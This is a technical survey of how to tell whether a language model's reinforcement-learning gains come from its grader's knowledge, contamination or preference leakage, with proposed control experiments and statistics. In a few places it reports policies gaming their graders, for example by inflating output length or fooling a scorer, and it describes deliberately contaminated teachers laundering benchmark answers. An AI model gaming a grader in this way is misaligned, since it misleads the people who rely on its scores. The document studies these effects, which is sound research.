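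Pass@k can also make an untrained model look more capable than it is. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses include the right one 23% of the time. A correct answer at large $k$ may come from luck or faulty reasoning. Guessing is less likely to succeed on tests that require a proof or a working program. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, says that contamination raises the untrained model's score and leaves less room for training to show an improvement. Both problems bias the comparison towards finding that training adds nothing new.

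Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. A policy that solves a problem once in a million attempts can formally solve it, but too rarely to be useful. If training raises that rate to one in two, a developer will reasonably call the result a new ability, even though a test with ten million attempts would show no change. A pass@k result is easiest to interpret when $k$ is the number of attempts that somebody could realistically make and check.

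## Graders that share data or preferences with the final test

A gain that came from the grader isn't necessarily a gain in general ability. A grader that has seen the benchmark can pass on answers that are useful nowhere else. An evaluator with the same preferences as the grader can reward the policy for habits that other readers wouldn't value. Both effects can raise F, the score with the full grader, while leaving E unchanged, so they look like a transfer of useful knowledge. (A policy that had itself seen the test is a different case, because its score is too high before training starts.)

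### Benchmark answers passed on through other questions

Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, deliberately trained a teacher model on the questions and answers of GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of 198 hard science questions with four options each. The teacher, a two-layer version of the early language model BERT, then scored 95% on the benchmark. They next trained a student of the same design to match the teacher's scores for each option on 20,000 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of medical exam questions. The student's training included no GPQA questions, but it answered 74% of them correctly. OpenAI's o1, a leading reasoning model at the time, scored 77%.

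They also varied the student's training. The table shows single runs.

| What the student trained on | GPQA score |
|---|---|
| Correct MedMCQA answers, no teacher | 25.8% |
| Correct answers, with 10% of the loss from the teacher's scores | 48.5% |
| The teacher's scores alone | 74.7% |
| The teacher's scores on only 500 questions | 49.0% |
| The teacher's scores, with random characters as the options | 56.6% |
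| The teacher's scores, with four identical options | 50.0% |

In the first row, the control, the student trained on the same medical questions without the contaminated teacher and scored no better than guessing, so any gain beyond that came from the teacher. The last two rows show that the medical content was mostly unnecessary. This resembles the classifier that learned to read digits from noise, which depended on having the same starting weights as its teacher. Every student in the study learned from a teacher in its own model family, so we don't know whether the answers would pass to a student from a different family.

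The effect is probably unusually large, because the teacher trained intensively on the test, whereas a typical grader's training data would include the test questions among trillions of other tokens. Larger students also gained less. Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters reached 36% and 39%. Some of that performance may come from the models' own knowledge, since Mansurov and colleagues give no scores for the same models without a contaminated teacher.

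### Which signals can carry an answer key

The full answer key to GPQA Diamond is only 396 bits, at 2 bits per question, and raising a guesser's accuracy from 25% to 74% takes about 150 bits. One long demonstration can hold that much, so capacity seldom prevents a grader from passing on test answers. Whether the training prompts include the test questions matters more.

If a grader has data from the final test, almost any signal it gives can reveal the answers. A critique can state them. On a test of 198 four-option questions, pass/fail grades can reveal each answer by elimination after at most three wrong guesses, so 594 grades would be enough to recover them all. Demonstrations reveal answers most directly. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared a model fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples with one whose training data included three copies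 of six benchmarks. The contaminated model's average score was 10.8 points higher.

If the training prompts don't include the test questions, fewer signals can carry the answers. Token probabilities still can, as the BERT students showed, and so can demonstrations if the teacher writes its own practice questions and reproduces the test from memory. Pass/fail grades on unrelated questions probably carry too little information to convey an answer key, which consists of hundreds of separate facts. Kim and Choi found that even detailed scores on unrelated text passed on only slight preferences.

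Some public models have memorized test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) let four base models keep writing after answering a test question, and counted how many other test questions they reproduced word for word with the reference answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% and under 1% of the same tests. When the researchers marked every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, while DeepSeek's fell from 78.0 to 76.5. This correction is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a question it has memorized. A developer who used ERNIE to write practice problems could easily put test questions into the policy's training data.

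Coding agents can also know the hidden tests that grade their work. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes an audit in which, in 23% of attempts, Kimi K3.1 stated rules from a benchmark's hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions. A grader with this knowledge could mark down work for breaking rules that the policy was never given, and so teach the policy to follow them.

There is much less evidence about contamination in reinforcement learning. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) describes itself as the first systematic study of the problem. Older detectors, which look for text that a model assigns unusually high probability, work poorly here because reinforcement learning rewards whole answers and doesn't train the model to reproduce a given text. Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, had more success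 detecting contamination from changes in the model's internal activity. Both studies examine contaminated training data, and neither measures how much of an answer key a contaminated grader can pass on through its grades.

Checking whether the grader itself has seen the test data is also difficult. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) gave 11 graders the first 150 words of essays from two public collections and compared their continuations with the real text. None of the 22 pairings of grader and collection showed signs of memorization, but the paper calls this kind of probe a weak detector of it. A grader could have learned an essay's score without being able to reproduce the essay.

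### Preference leakage

An evaluator can favour a policy even if nobody has seen the test. When GPT-4 was both grader and evaluator in Sharma and colleagues' experiments, for example, a policy could score well by learning GPT-4's tastes. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured a closely related bias, in which an evaluator favours students of a teacher it is related to. They distinguish three kinds of relationship:

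- **Same model:** one model is both teacher and evaluator.
- **Inheritance:** one of the two was fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs.
- **Same family:** the two are different versions or sizes of one model line, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo.

In the main experiment, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the fine-tuned copies' answers in pairs.

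Let $w_{ij}$ be the win rate that evaluator $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, and let $a_i=(w_{ii}+w_{ij})/2$ be that student's average win rate under the two evaluators. The preference leakage score is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j)=\frac12\left(\frac{w_{ii}-a_i}{a_i}+\frac{w_{jj}-a_j}{a_j}\right).$$

On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o's student had a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student when GPT-4o was the judge but only 36.8% when Gemini was, so the choice of judge changed the winner. The average of the two rates is 45.95%, and 55.1% is 19.9% above it. For Gemini's student, the win rates were 63.2% with Gemini as the judge and 44.9% with GPT-4o, and the same calculation gives 16.9%. The leakage score is the average of 19.9% and 16.9%, which is 18.4%. When the students are about equally good, the score is close to the difference between the two judges' win rates, which is 18.3 points here.

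The table shows how the score depended on the relationship, averaged over two tests, with GPT and Gemini models as evaluators.

| Relationship between teacher and evaluator | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the evaluator's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

A low score doesn't prove that an evaluator is unbiased. With GPT-4o and Llama as the two evaluators, the score was close to zero, which could mean that neither was biased or that they shared the same biases. If they shared biases, using Llama to check a student of GPT-4o would not reveal them.

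These students imitated complete answers. In a run closer to AI feedback, the models only chose between pairs of answers, and DPO trained the policies on those choices. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for imitation, as expected when a choice carries much less information than a complete answer. But this was a single stage of DPO on fixed pairs, and a policy that trains against a grader for thousands of steps has more opportunity to learn the grader's preferences.

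### Why the bias is hard to notice

An evaluator can favour its student's answers without being able to identify them. When Li and colleagues asked evaluators to pick out their own students' answers, the evaluators were right 30% to 53% of the time, no better than guessing. A small classifier trained for the task identified which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the answers did contain a recognizable trace, much of it in the style and formatting. Rewriting the answers to remove distinctive style reduced one leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%.

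The bias also grew steadily with the share of training data that came from the related teacher, with no threshold below which it disappeared. Few developers publish enough about their data for outsiders to work out that share. The bias was smallest on mathematics and larger on writing and programming, where several answers can be good.

A test for favouritism can mislead if it doesn't separate bias from answer quality. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had evaluators from four model families compare answers from all four. The Qwen evaluator supported its own family 16 points more than it supported the others, while the Yi evaluator didn't support its own family more than the others. But Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's the worst, so these results mixed bias with quality. Awuni and colleagues then compared how much support the same answers received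 from evaluators inside and outside the family. By this measure, all four evaluators favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

Familiarity may explain much of this. On average, evaluators gave each token in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave tokens in other families' answers. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. If evaluators prefer text they find predictable, a policy that has learned to write like the grader will do well with any evaluator from the grader's family.

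### Re-grading a gain with outside evaluators

The usual check is to have a different model score the same outputs. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) did this for policies that write step-by-step instructions for tasks such as cooking or selling property. The grader compared each set of instructions with a reference from the web and checked for any mistake or omission serious enough to prevent success. The table shows the percentage of outputs with no such mistake or omission before and after reinforcement learning, with the gain in brackets.

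| Policy | Training grader | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.29 → 43.52 (+13.23) | 27.13 → 36.28 (+9.15) | 15.66 → 24.83 (+9.17) |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.52 → 48.62 (+10.10) | 32.63 → 41.39 (+8.76) | 20.10 → 28.13 (+8.03) |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 27.30 → 37.89 (+10.59) | 20.63 → 31.71 (+11.09) | 13.53 → 20.30 (+6.77) |

All the gains persisted under the outside evaluators, which is good evidence that the policies hadn't only learned the training grader's quirks. Qwen3-4B gained 13 points under the training grader and about 9 under both outside evaluators, but this doesn't show that the other 4 points were false, because evaluators use their scales differently. Gemini was much stricter and passed only about half as many of the untrained policy's outputs as the training grader did. Relative to its starting score, Qwen3-4B improved more under Gemini (59%) than under the training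 grader (44%).

Suppose training changes the real quality of the outputs by $q$. The gain that evaluator $k$ reports is roughly

$$\Delta_k=a_k\,q+b_k,$$

where $a_k$ is how many points the score rises per unit of real improvement, and $b_k$ is the effect of changes that the evaluator likes but that don't make the instructions better. The gap between the training grader $T$ and an outside evaluator $O$ is then

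$$\Delta_T-\Delta_O=(a_T-a_O)\,q+(b_T-b_O).$$

The gap between the gains measured by two evaluators reflects a difference in bias only if real improvement raises both evaluators' scores by the same amount. A developer can estimate how much their scales differ by having both score several models that never trained against either of them. Even if the scales match, any bias the evaluators share cancels out of the gap, so both can show the same gain when part of it is false.

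The Olmo result under GPT-5 shows why a single gap is weak evidence. The gain was half a point larger with GPT-5 as the grader than with the training grader. If that gap measured how much the policy had learned of its training grader's preferences, the amount would be negative, which is impossible. The difference is also small enough to be chance, even with 7,000 test questions.

GPT-5, one of the evaluators in this experiment, is also related to the training grader, a Qwen3-8B model fine-tuned on about 73,000 of GPT-5's judgments. Gemini is the more independent check, but all three graders used the same reference instructions and would tend to repeat any errors in them.

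The grader and the final test may also share a preference for length. In an earlier version of the training, without a reward for staying close to the reference length, Qwen3-8B's outputs grew to 1.5 times that length and its score reached 67.0 instead of 48.6. Chang and colleagues attribute the extra points to gaming the grader. An outside evaluator that also favored long answers would have made much of that gain look real.

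Re-grading can test whether a gain is real, but not where it came from. The training grader had learned from GPT-5 and could see a reference, so the entire gain could be knowledge transferred from those two sources, even if every evaluator agreed on its size.

### What each remedy can fix

Most remedies address only one of the two problems.

| Remedy | Benchmark answers from the grader | Preferences shared with the grader |
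|---|---|---|
| Evaluator from an unrelated family | No help | Reduces the bias |
| Human ratings | No help | Reduces the bias |
| Answers that a program can check | No help | Removes the bias |
| Questions written after the training cutoff | Rules out memorized answers | No help |

The simplest option is to use an unrelated evaluator, but it can be hard to know which models are unrelated because many have trained on each other's outputs. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that a majority vote of five evaluators from different families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. In Li and colleagues' tests, telling an evaluator to be impartial didn't help, but correcting its scores with human-labelled examples of similar comparisons cut their measure of biased errors from 17.8 to 7.3.

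Human raters don't share a model family with the grader, but their ratings are expensive and noisy. Chang and colleagues paid $3,600 for three people to label 200 outputs, while GPT-5 could grade all 7,000 for about $15. At the same rate, human labels for the full test would cost $126,000. With 200 outputs before training and 200 after, the standard error of a gain is about 5 points, too large to distinguish a gain of 13 from a gain of 9. People can also like the same superficial features as the grader, such as a confident tone, so they need clear instructions about what counts as an improvement.

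When answers are checkable and a program checks them, the grader's preferences don't matter. Pombal and colleagues gave model graders objective criteria, such as whether a text contained commas or a program passed a test, but some were still more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass an output if they had written it themselves. When no program can check the answer, giving the grader the correct one is a reasonable substitute. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) studied how irrelevant information affects models' exam answers, with Grok and Gemini both grading against the verified answer. Their grades showed accuracy losses of 15.0 and 15.2 points, so the choice of grader made little difference.

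Many useful abilities can't be measured by tests with checkable answers, and a checkable test of a different ability is a poor substitute. The how-to policies' average scores on 12 other benchmarks, most of them checkable, rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 points. This shows that the training did little harm to other abilities, but not whether the policies' instructions got better.

### Questions written after the cutoff

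A grader can't have memorized a question that didn't exist when its training data were collected. The relevant cutoff is the latest one among all the models whose knowledge could have reached the policy. For the how-to policies, those models include both the grader and GPT-5, which taught it. Mansurov and colleagues showed why earlier teachers matter by using each student to teach the next. The fifth student still scored 72% on GPQA.

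New test questions don't prevent every leak. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies leaks by the remedy that fails to stop each one. Keeping a test private protects only its questions. A model may still have read the source documents, or learned the outcome of an event that the test treats as future. Asking about events after the model's training cutoff prevents both problems, but a new question can still follow a familiar pattern. An agent with internet access may also find the answer during the test, whatever its cutoff.

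A developer can test for learned patterns by changing the details of familiar tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports scores on 89 programming tasks before and after changes to their requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the changed tasks were harder, so a developer can check whether a gain depends on familiar patterns by testing the policy on both versions before and after training. If the gain is much smaller on the changed tasks, the policy probably learned something from the grader that was specific to the originals.

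Good new questions are also scarce. For *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai bar examiners wrote new exam questions and model answers before anyone took the test, which ruled out memorized answers. But there were only three questions, and the legal code they drew on was public. A new test also becomes less useful as it is reused. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that repeated scoring on the same questions can leak information about a test to a model. A developer who keeps adjusting the grader until the policy's score on the new test goes up is using that test for training.

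## Designing an experiment that attributes the gain

Suppose a developer trains a small policy on mathematics problems, and its test score rises from 40% to 60%. The grader is a larger model with a worked solution in its prompt. To find the source of this gain, the developer can train the same policy again with graders that have less knowledge and measure how much of it remains. The runs give only total scores, so the developer also needs to check on which questions the policy improved and whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.

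### Six runs

The first four runs use the untrained policy (B), an uninformative grader (U), a grader with no more knowledge than the policy (E) and the full grader (F). Two more runs, G and D, help explain the result.

| Run | What the policy trains on | What the run removes | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Nothing | All training | A bad prompt that makes the policy look weak |
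| U | Random or shuffled grades | Information about which answers are good | Information about which problems to practise |
| E | Grades from a frozen copy of the untrained policy | Knowledge that the policy lacks | Extra noise in the copy's grades |
| G | Grades from the larger model without the solution or rubric | Knowledge in the grader's prompt | Solutions that the larger model has memorized |
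| F | Grades from the larger model with the solution | Nothing | Preferences that the grader shares with the final test |
| D | The larger model's own answers, by imitation | Grading | Gains in style without gains in ability |

Run U needs grades that resemble the real ones but carry no information about the answers. The developer can shuffle the full grader's scores among the eight answers to each problem, which keeps the number of passes the same. But a problem produces no update if all eight answers get the same grade, so shuffled grades still concentrate training on the problems where the full grader's verdicts were mixed. Grading each answer by a weighted coin flip with the same average pass rate avoids this. Random grades have helped some models a lot and harmed others, so a result from a different policy can't replace this run.

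Run E can follow *Grad2Reward* (2026), which uses a frozen copy of the initial policy as its grader, so the gains can't come from a superior outside model. The copy should stay frozen because a grader that improved along with the policy would soon contain more knowledge than the starting policy did. The grader's prompt also shouldn't include a rubric from a stronger model.

Run G separates the larger model's existing knowledge from the information it gets from the solution. If the grader writes critiques, the developer should add a run that replaces each critique with a verdict alone.

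Run D follows Sharma and colleagues, who fine-tuned policies on answers from the model that also served as the grader. The larger model should see the worked solution when it writes the answers for run D, since otherwise this run would draw on less knowledge than run F. Run D shows whether the developer could have got the same result without any grading, but it doesn't measure a share of the gain.

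### What has to stay the same

All runs should use the same prompts, the same number of answers per prompt and the same number of updates. They should also match in how often the policy sees each question, because Yue and Vance found that policies repeated wrong answers that their grader had rewarded, and that this tendency grew mainly with repeated visits to a question and very little with extra training steps. The full grader shouldn't help choose the training problems, because its knowledge would then influence every run.

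The policy and the grader must each use the same reasoning mode in every run. Li and colleagues found that, in self-distillation, most of the apparent benefit of the solution came from a difference in reasoning mode between student and teacher.

Output length is harder to control. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published reasoning models with the models they had started from. An answer that reaches the token limit before it is complete scores zero, so a model can improve just by finishing sooner. If $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the shares of answers that finish before and after training, and $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the accuracies of the finished answers, the change in score is

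$$\underbrace{(f_1-f_0)\,a_1}_{\text{finishing}}+\underbrace{f_0\,(a_1-a_0)}_{\text{reliability}}.$$

Yang's full version has a third part for problems that only one of the two models can solve. Suppose a policy finishes 60% of its answers before training and 90% afterwards, and 70% of the finished answers are right both times. Its score rises from 42% to 63% only because it finishes more answers.

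Finishing within the token limit accounted for 82% of the changes that Yang measured at limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. On problems where training had helped at 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the original models 44%, but the original models scored 80% on the same problems when they had 64,000 tokens. The developer should therefore test every run at the training limit and at a much higher one.

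The choice of grader can also change output length. When Zhang and colleagues compared three graders in the QUBRIC experiments, Claude Sonnet rewarded longer responses, and the policy trained with it hit the token limit on more test answers.

Finally, the developer needs to set the rule for choosing a checkpoint before seeing any test scores. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent random error of about 3 points, the highest-scoring one will look 4 to 5 points better than it is. Comparing checkpoints from different training steps can also mislead. In the AMPLE-MATH experiments, Zhang and colleagues saw an apparent benefit from supervising more of each response, but most of it disappeared when they compared checkpoints from the same step.

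### Reading the scores

Here is an invented set of results:

| Run | Score | Difference from the row above | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: untrained policy | 40 | – | – |
| U: random grades | 46 | 6 | Elicitation |
| E: frozen copy as grader | 52 | 6 | Optimization |
| G: larger model, no solution | 57 | 5 | Transfer of the larger model's own knowledge |
| F: larger model with solution | 60 | 3 | Transfer from the solution |

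The elicitation gain is 6 points, the optimization gain is 6 and the transfer gain is 8, so another developer with a similar policy but without a better-informed grader should expect to gain about 12 of the 20 points. If run D scored 58, imitating the larger model would have worked almost as well as training on its grades, and might have been cheaper.

Differences can also be negative. If random grades damaged the policy and run U scored 34, the elicitation gain would be −6 points and the optimization gain 18. Six of those 18 points would only make up for the damage in run U, so the larger gain wouldn't mean that the frozen copy's grades had become three times as useful. It helps to also report the difference between E and B, which is 12 points in both cases.

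### When teacher and grader overlap

A single series of runs can mislead, because the split depends on the order. Suppose the policy first imitates a teacher and then trains with a grader, and the developer can use a weak or a strong model for each role. These scores are also invented, but they resemble the pattern that Sharma and colleagues found:

| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
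| Weak teacher | 50 | 60 |
| Strong teacher | 63 | 64 |

If the developer upgrades the grader first, the better grader adds 10 points and the better teacher then adds 4. If the developer upgrades the teacher first, the better teacher adds 13 points and the better grader then adds only 1. The total gain is 14 points either way, but the share credited to the grader depends on the order of the upgrades.

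The same thing happens in real data. On the training problems where one of Yang's models had earned rewards, finishing accounted for 71% of the gain in one order, and for 50% when Yang split the overlap evenly. *Concorde* (2025), a paper on predicting processor speed, gives an example where shrinking one component seems to cause nearly all of the slowdown or almost none, depending on which component the engineers shrink first.

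The usual remedy is to average over all orders. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) explains this method for bank forecasts. The average is called the Shapley value, after the economist who introduced it in game theory. With $k$ factors, and $v(S)$ for the score when the developer has upgraded the factors in the set $S$, the value of factor $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

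The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in $S$ come before $i$. With two factors there are only two orders, so

$$\phi_{\text{grader}}=\tfrac12(60-50)+\tfrac12(64-63)=5.5,$$

$$\phi_{\text{teacher}}=\tfrac12(63-50)+\tfrac12(64-60)=8.5.$$

The two values add up to 14. This calculation needs a score for every combination of factors, so three factors, such as the teacher, the grader and the reference solution, require eight combinations, or 24 runs with three seeds each. *HyperSHAP* (2025) uses the same approach to measure the importance of an algorithm's settings.

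A Shapley value is a poor guide to what an upgrade will achieve. In this example, a better grader adds 10 points with a weak teacher and 1 point with a strong one, so no developer would gain the average of 5.5. The average also hides that the gains from the two upgrades mostly overlap, so the developer should publish all four scores alongside it.

### A weaker grader is also a noisier one

The frozen copy in run E has less knowledge than the larger model but also makes more mistakes, so some of the transfer gain may come from more reliable grading. Wang (2026) had a similar problem in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, which trained policies against graders of different strength in 12 combinations. The more accurate graders were harder to fool, but there were too few combinations to separate the effect of a grader's accuracy from that of its lead over the policy.

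Graders also differ in how finely they distinguish answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training can be slow when the rewards for a policy's outputs vary little. Before training, the developer can check for this by measuring how often two answers to the same prompt tie and how often all the answers to a prompt get the same score. Both measures come from Zhang and colleagues, who studied graders for open-ended tasks. If the frozen copy produces many more ties than the larger model, run E may fall behind because it has fewer useful updates.

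An extra run can test whether the number of errors matters. Suppose the full grader is right 90% of the time and the frozen copy 75%. If the developer reverses each of the full grader's verdicts with probability $q$, its accuracy becomes

$$0.9\,(1-q)+0.1\,q,$$

which is 75% when $q$ is about 19%. If the policy's score then falls from 60 to 52, the higher error rate is enough to explain the difference between F and E. Even this result wouldn't rule out transfer, because the larger model may make fewer mistakes for the very reason that it knows more. The developer can also let the frozen copy grade each answer many times and average the results. If run E then catches up with run F, the copy had needed more computation and no extra knowledge.

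Random errors don't fully reproduce the effects of real ones, because the effects depend on which questions the grader gets wrong. Yue and Vance showed this using 750 training questions, twelve of which asked for the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire, and were ones Llama answered correctly. They copied a strict grader's verdicts on all the training questions and changed only those twelve by hand. When the altered grader accepted all twelve answers, the trained policy said "I don't know" to 31% of the other former-state capital questions that it could answer before training. When the grader rejected all twelve, it did so for 97%. The policy's overall rate of saying "I don't know" was about the same in both cases, so two graders with nearly equal error rates can produce very different policies.

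### Which questions improved

The total gain doesn't show whether the policy improved on the questions where the grader's knowledge should have helped. To find out, the developer can ask the untrained policy and the grader each question many times, without showing either one the solution, and sort the questions by which of the two could answer them.

| | Grader could answer | Grader couldn't answer |
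|---|---|---|
| Policy sometimes right | Transfer or practice | Practice |
| Policy never right | Mainly transfer | Practice on related questions, or luck |

If the grader's answers reached the policy, run F should beat run E mostly on questions that only the grader could answer. If F's lead is just as large on questions that neither the grader nor the policy could answer, the grader's answers don't explain the lead. Questions the grader can answer also tend to be easier, so the comparison should use questions on which the policy had similar success before training.

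In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) sorted questions by how well the model did on them before training. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions without reasoning first, and rewarded only correct answers. They removed every test question about a fact that appeared in training. For each remaining question, they sampled 128 answers from the model as it was before this training. The table covers the questions for which the model's default answer was wrong before training.

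| Correct answers among the 128 samples | Share that training corrected |
|---|---|
| 65 or more | About 84% |
| 9 to 16 | About 52% |
| None | 6% to 13% |

Because the grades never covered the tested facts, most of this improvement must have come from knowledge the models already had. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) supports this with a stricter separation between training and test facts. Training on rare facts helped a model recall common facts involving different kinds of relation.

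In the last row, "never right" can include questions the policy can sometimes answer correctly, because an answer with a 1% probability fails to appear in 128 samples 28% of the time. Yang and colleagues also trained models only on questions with no correct answer among the samples. These questions made up about 18% of the training data but produced about 83% of the full gain, because correct answers occasionally turned up during training and the rewards made them more common. A gain on such questions is therefore weak evidence of transfer unless run E shows a smaller gain.

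Sorting also creates false gains if the developer uses the same answers to sort the questions and to measure the starting score. Questions on which the policy was unlucky will then seem to improve without any training. Yang's study of reasoning models avoids this by using four answers to choose problems and four others to score them. It also counts losses as well as gains. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, there were 128 cases in which a trained model solved a physics problem that the original model had got wrong in all eight attempts, and 153 cases of the reverse. The 128 gains alone would therefore have been poor evidence of new knowledge.

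Yue and Vance's low estimate of what Sonnet's knowledge added also came from counting changes in both directions. With Sonnet as the grader, 2.0 answers per hundred changed from wrong to right and 1.5 from right to wrong. With the policy's own vote as the grader, the figures were 0.8 and 1.1. By the same count, the knowledge of a grader that could read the reference answer added 1.2 correct answers per hundred.

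They also put the questions directly to one of their graders. At its strictest setting, this grader had rejected many right answers, but it could answer 67 to 81% of those questions correctly itself. A grader can evidently know the right answer and still reject it, so the developer should also record the grader's verdicts.

These small effects may be partly due to limited training. Yue and Vance used 750 questions per run and a penalty that kept the policy close to its starting point. When they forced policies trained with well-informed graders to answer every question, accuracy was within half a point of the untrained model's. Yang and colleagues used up to 10,000 questions and raised Llama's accuracy on one of the same datasets from 30% to 46%. With more training, a grader's knowledge might also spread further.

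### Facts that only the grader knows

Graders that know more also have other strengths, such as grading more carefully, and sorting questions can't fully separate the effects of those strengths from the effect of knowledge. A cleaner test is to teach invented facts to the grader alone.

1. The developer writes 400 questions about things that don't exist, such as the year in which two fictional cities signed a treaty, with four possible answers to each.
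2. Two copies of the grader learn different answers. The first might learn that the treaty dates from 1412, and the second that it dates from 1437.
3. One policy trains under each grader. Half of the invented questions appear among the ordinary training prompts, and the other half don't appear at all.
4. Both policies then answer all 400 questions.

If each policy prefers its own grader's answers, the graders have passed on facts. Anything the two graders share, such as strictness or style, affects both policies equally and cancels out. Without transfer, a policy should choose its own grader's answer about 25% of the time, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points on 200 questions.

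With only four options, the policy can learn the facts in its training prompts by elimination. The developer should therefore reword those questions and also ask about consequences of the facts, such as which of two treaties came first. The experiment is also worth repeating without the options. The policy would then rarely guess the right year, so the grader would have almost nothing to reward. On the 200 questions that never appeared in training, both policies should stay at chance. If either policy favors its own grader's answers on those questions, that would point to a hidden channel.

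No published study seems to have planted invented facts in the grader alone and then tested the policy for them. Yue and Vance came close with a grader that rewarded a fixed, arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, 83 to 85% of the policies' wrong answers on the training questions were ones the grader rewarded. On new questions the share was 35 to 36%, which is what chance would give. This suggests that the policy would learn planted facts only for the questions it trained on. But connected facts might spread more widely, because they have consequences the policy could work out and an arbitrary rule has none.

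The paired runs that Kim and Choi used to detect a planted preference would suit this experiment. They trained 8 to 28 pairs for each combination of conditions. Changes shared by both runs in a pair varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the effect, so a single run would probably have missed it.

Yang tried five methods of teaching an 8-billion-parameter model to set up physics problems that it could rarely solve. They included hints, a teacher's derivations and a reward for correct set-ups. The four methods with usable results showed no clear benefit on new problems beyond ordinary reinforcement learning, which raised the score from 16% to 26%. The test could have detected a benefit about a third the size of that gain, but each method was run only once. The reward for correct set-ups came closest to adding knowledge to a grader, but the model learned to fool the scorer.

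The developer could also remove knowledge from the full grader by unlearning, which trains a model to suppress what it knows about a topic. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), new students learn from teachers that have undergone unlearning, but by imitation rather than from grades. Unlearning can make a grader worse in general. A second grader that has unlearned an unrelated topic would show how much of the effect comes from this damage.

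A developer could also train one policy with each of two versions of a grader that have different training cutoffs, and test both policies on events between the cutoffs. The newer grader will usually be better in other ways too, so the developer should also compare the policies on events that both graders could know about. If the newer grader's advantage is no larger on the recent events, its knowledge of them isn't the cause.

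### How many questions and how many runs

On a test of $n$ questions, a score of $p$ has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}},$$

as Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Two policies that answer the same questions tend to find the same ones hard, and a paired comparison uses this by looking at the difference on each question. The table assumes scores near 50%, one answer per question and, for the paired comparison, a correlation of 0.5 between the two policies' results.

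| Questions | Standard error of one score | Smallest significant difference, unpaired | Smallest significant difference, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 points | 25 points | 18 points |
| 384 | 2.6 points | 7 points | 5 points |

With 384 questions, the hypothetical 8-point transfer gain would be significant in both a paired and an unpaired comparison. The two 6-point gains would be significant only in the paired comparison, and the 3-point gain from the solution wouldn't be significant in either. Under the same assumptions, an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference would require about 2,200 questions. Miller's example, which assumes no random variation in the answers to a question, needs 969.

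Sampling several answers to each question reduces the random variation in a model's score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that on HumanEval (164 programming problems), a typical pair of models has to differ by about 11 points to be told apart in an unpaired comparison, by 8 in a paired one, and by only 2 to 4 if the paired comparison also averages many answers to each problem. But extra answers don't add new questions, so treating twelve answers to each of 30 problems as 360 independent results would make the error look much too small. A smooth training curve can mislead in the same way, because every point on it comes from the same questions.

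Very small tests also give noisy scores. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that changing only the evaluation's random seed could move a model's score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 by up to 15 points. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the usual error bars on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Published error bars may be too narrow in any case. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical standard errors are 40 to 60% too small, so the true ones would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

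Results also vary by chance from one training run to the next. If scores from repeated runs with the same grader have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.8 points from this cause alone, however many questions the test has. Averaging four runs with each grader reduces it to 1.4. The variation can be much larger for particular kinds of question. In five of Yue and Vance's runs with the same grader and threshold, Llama refused between 10% and 68% of the former-state capitals it had known.

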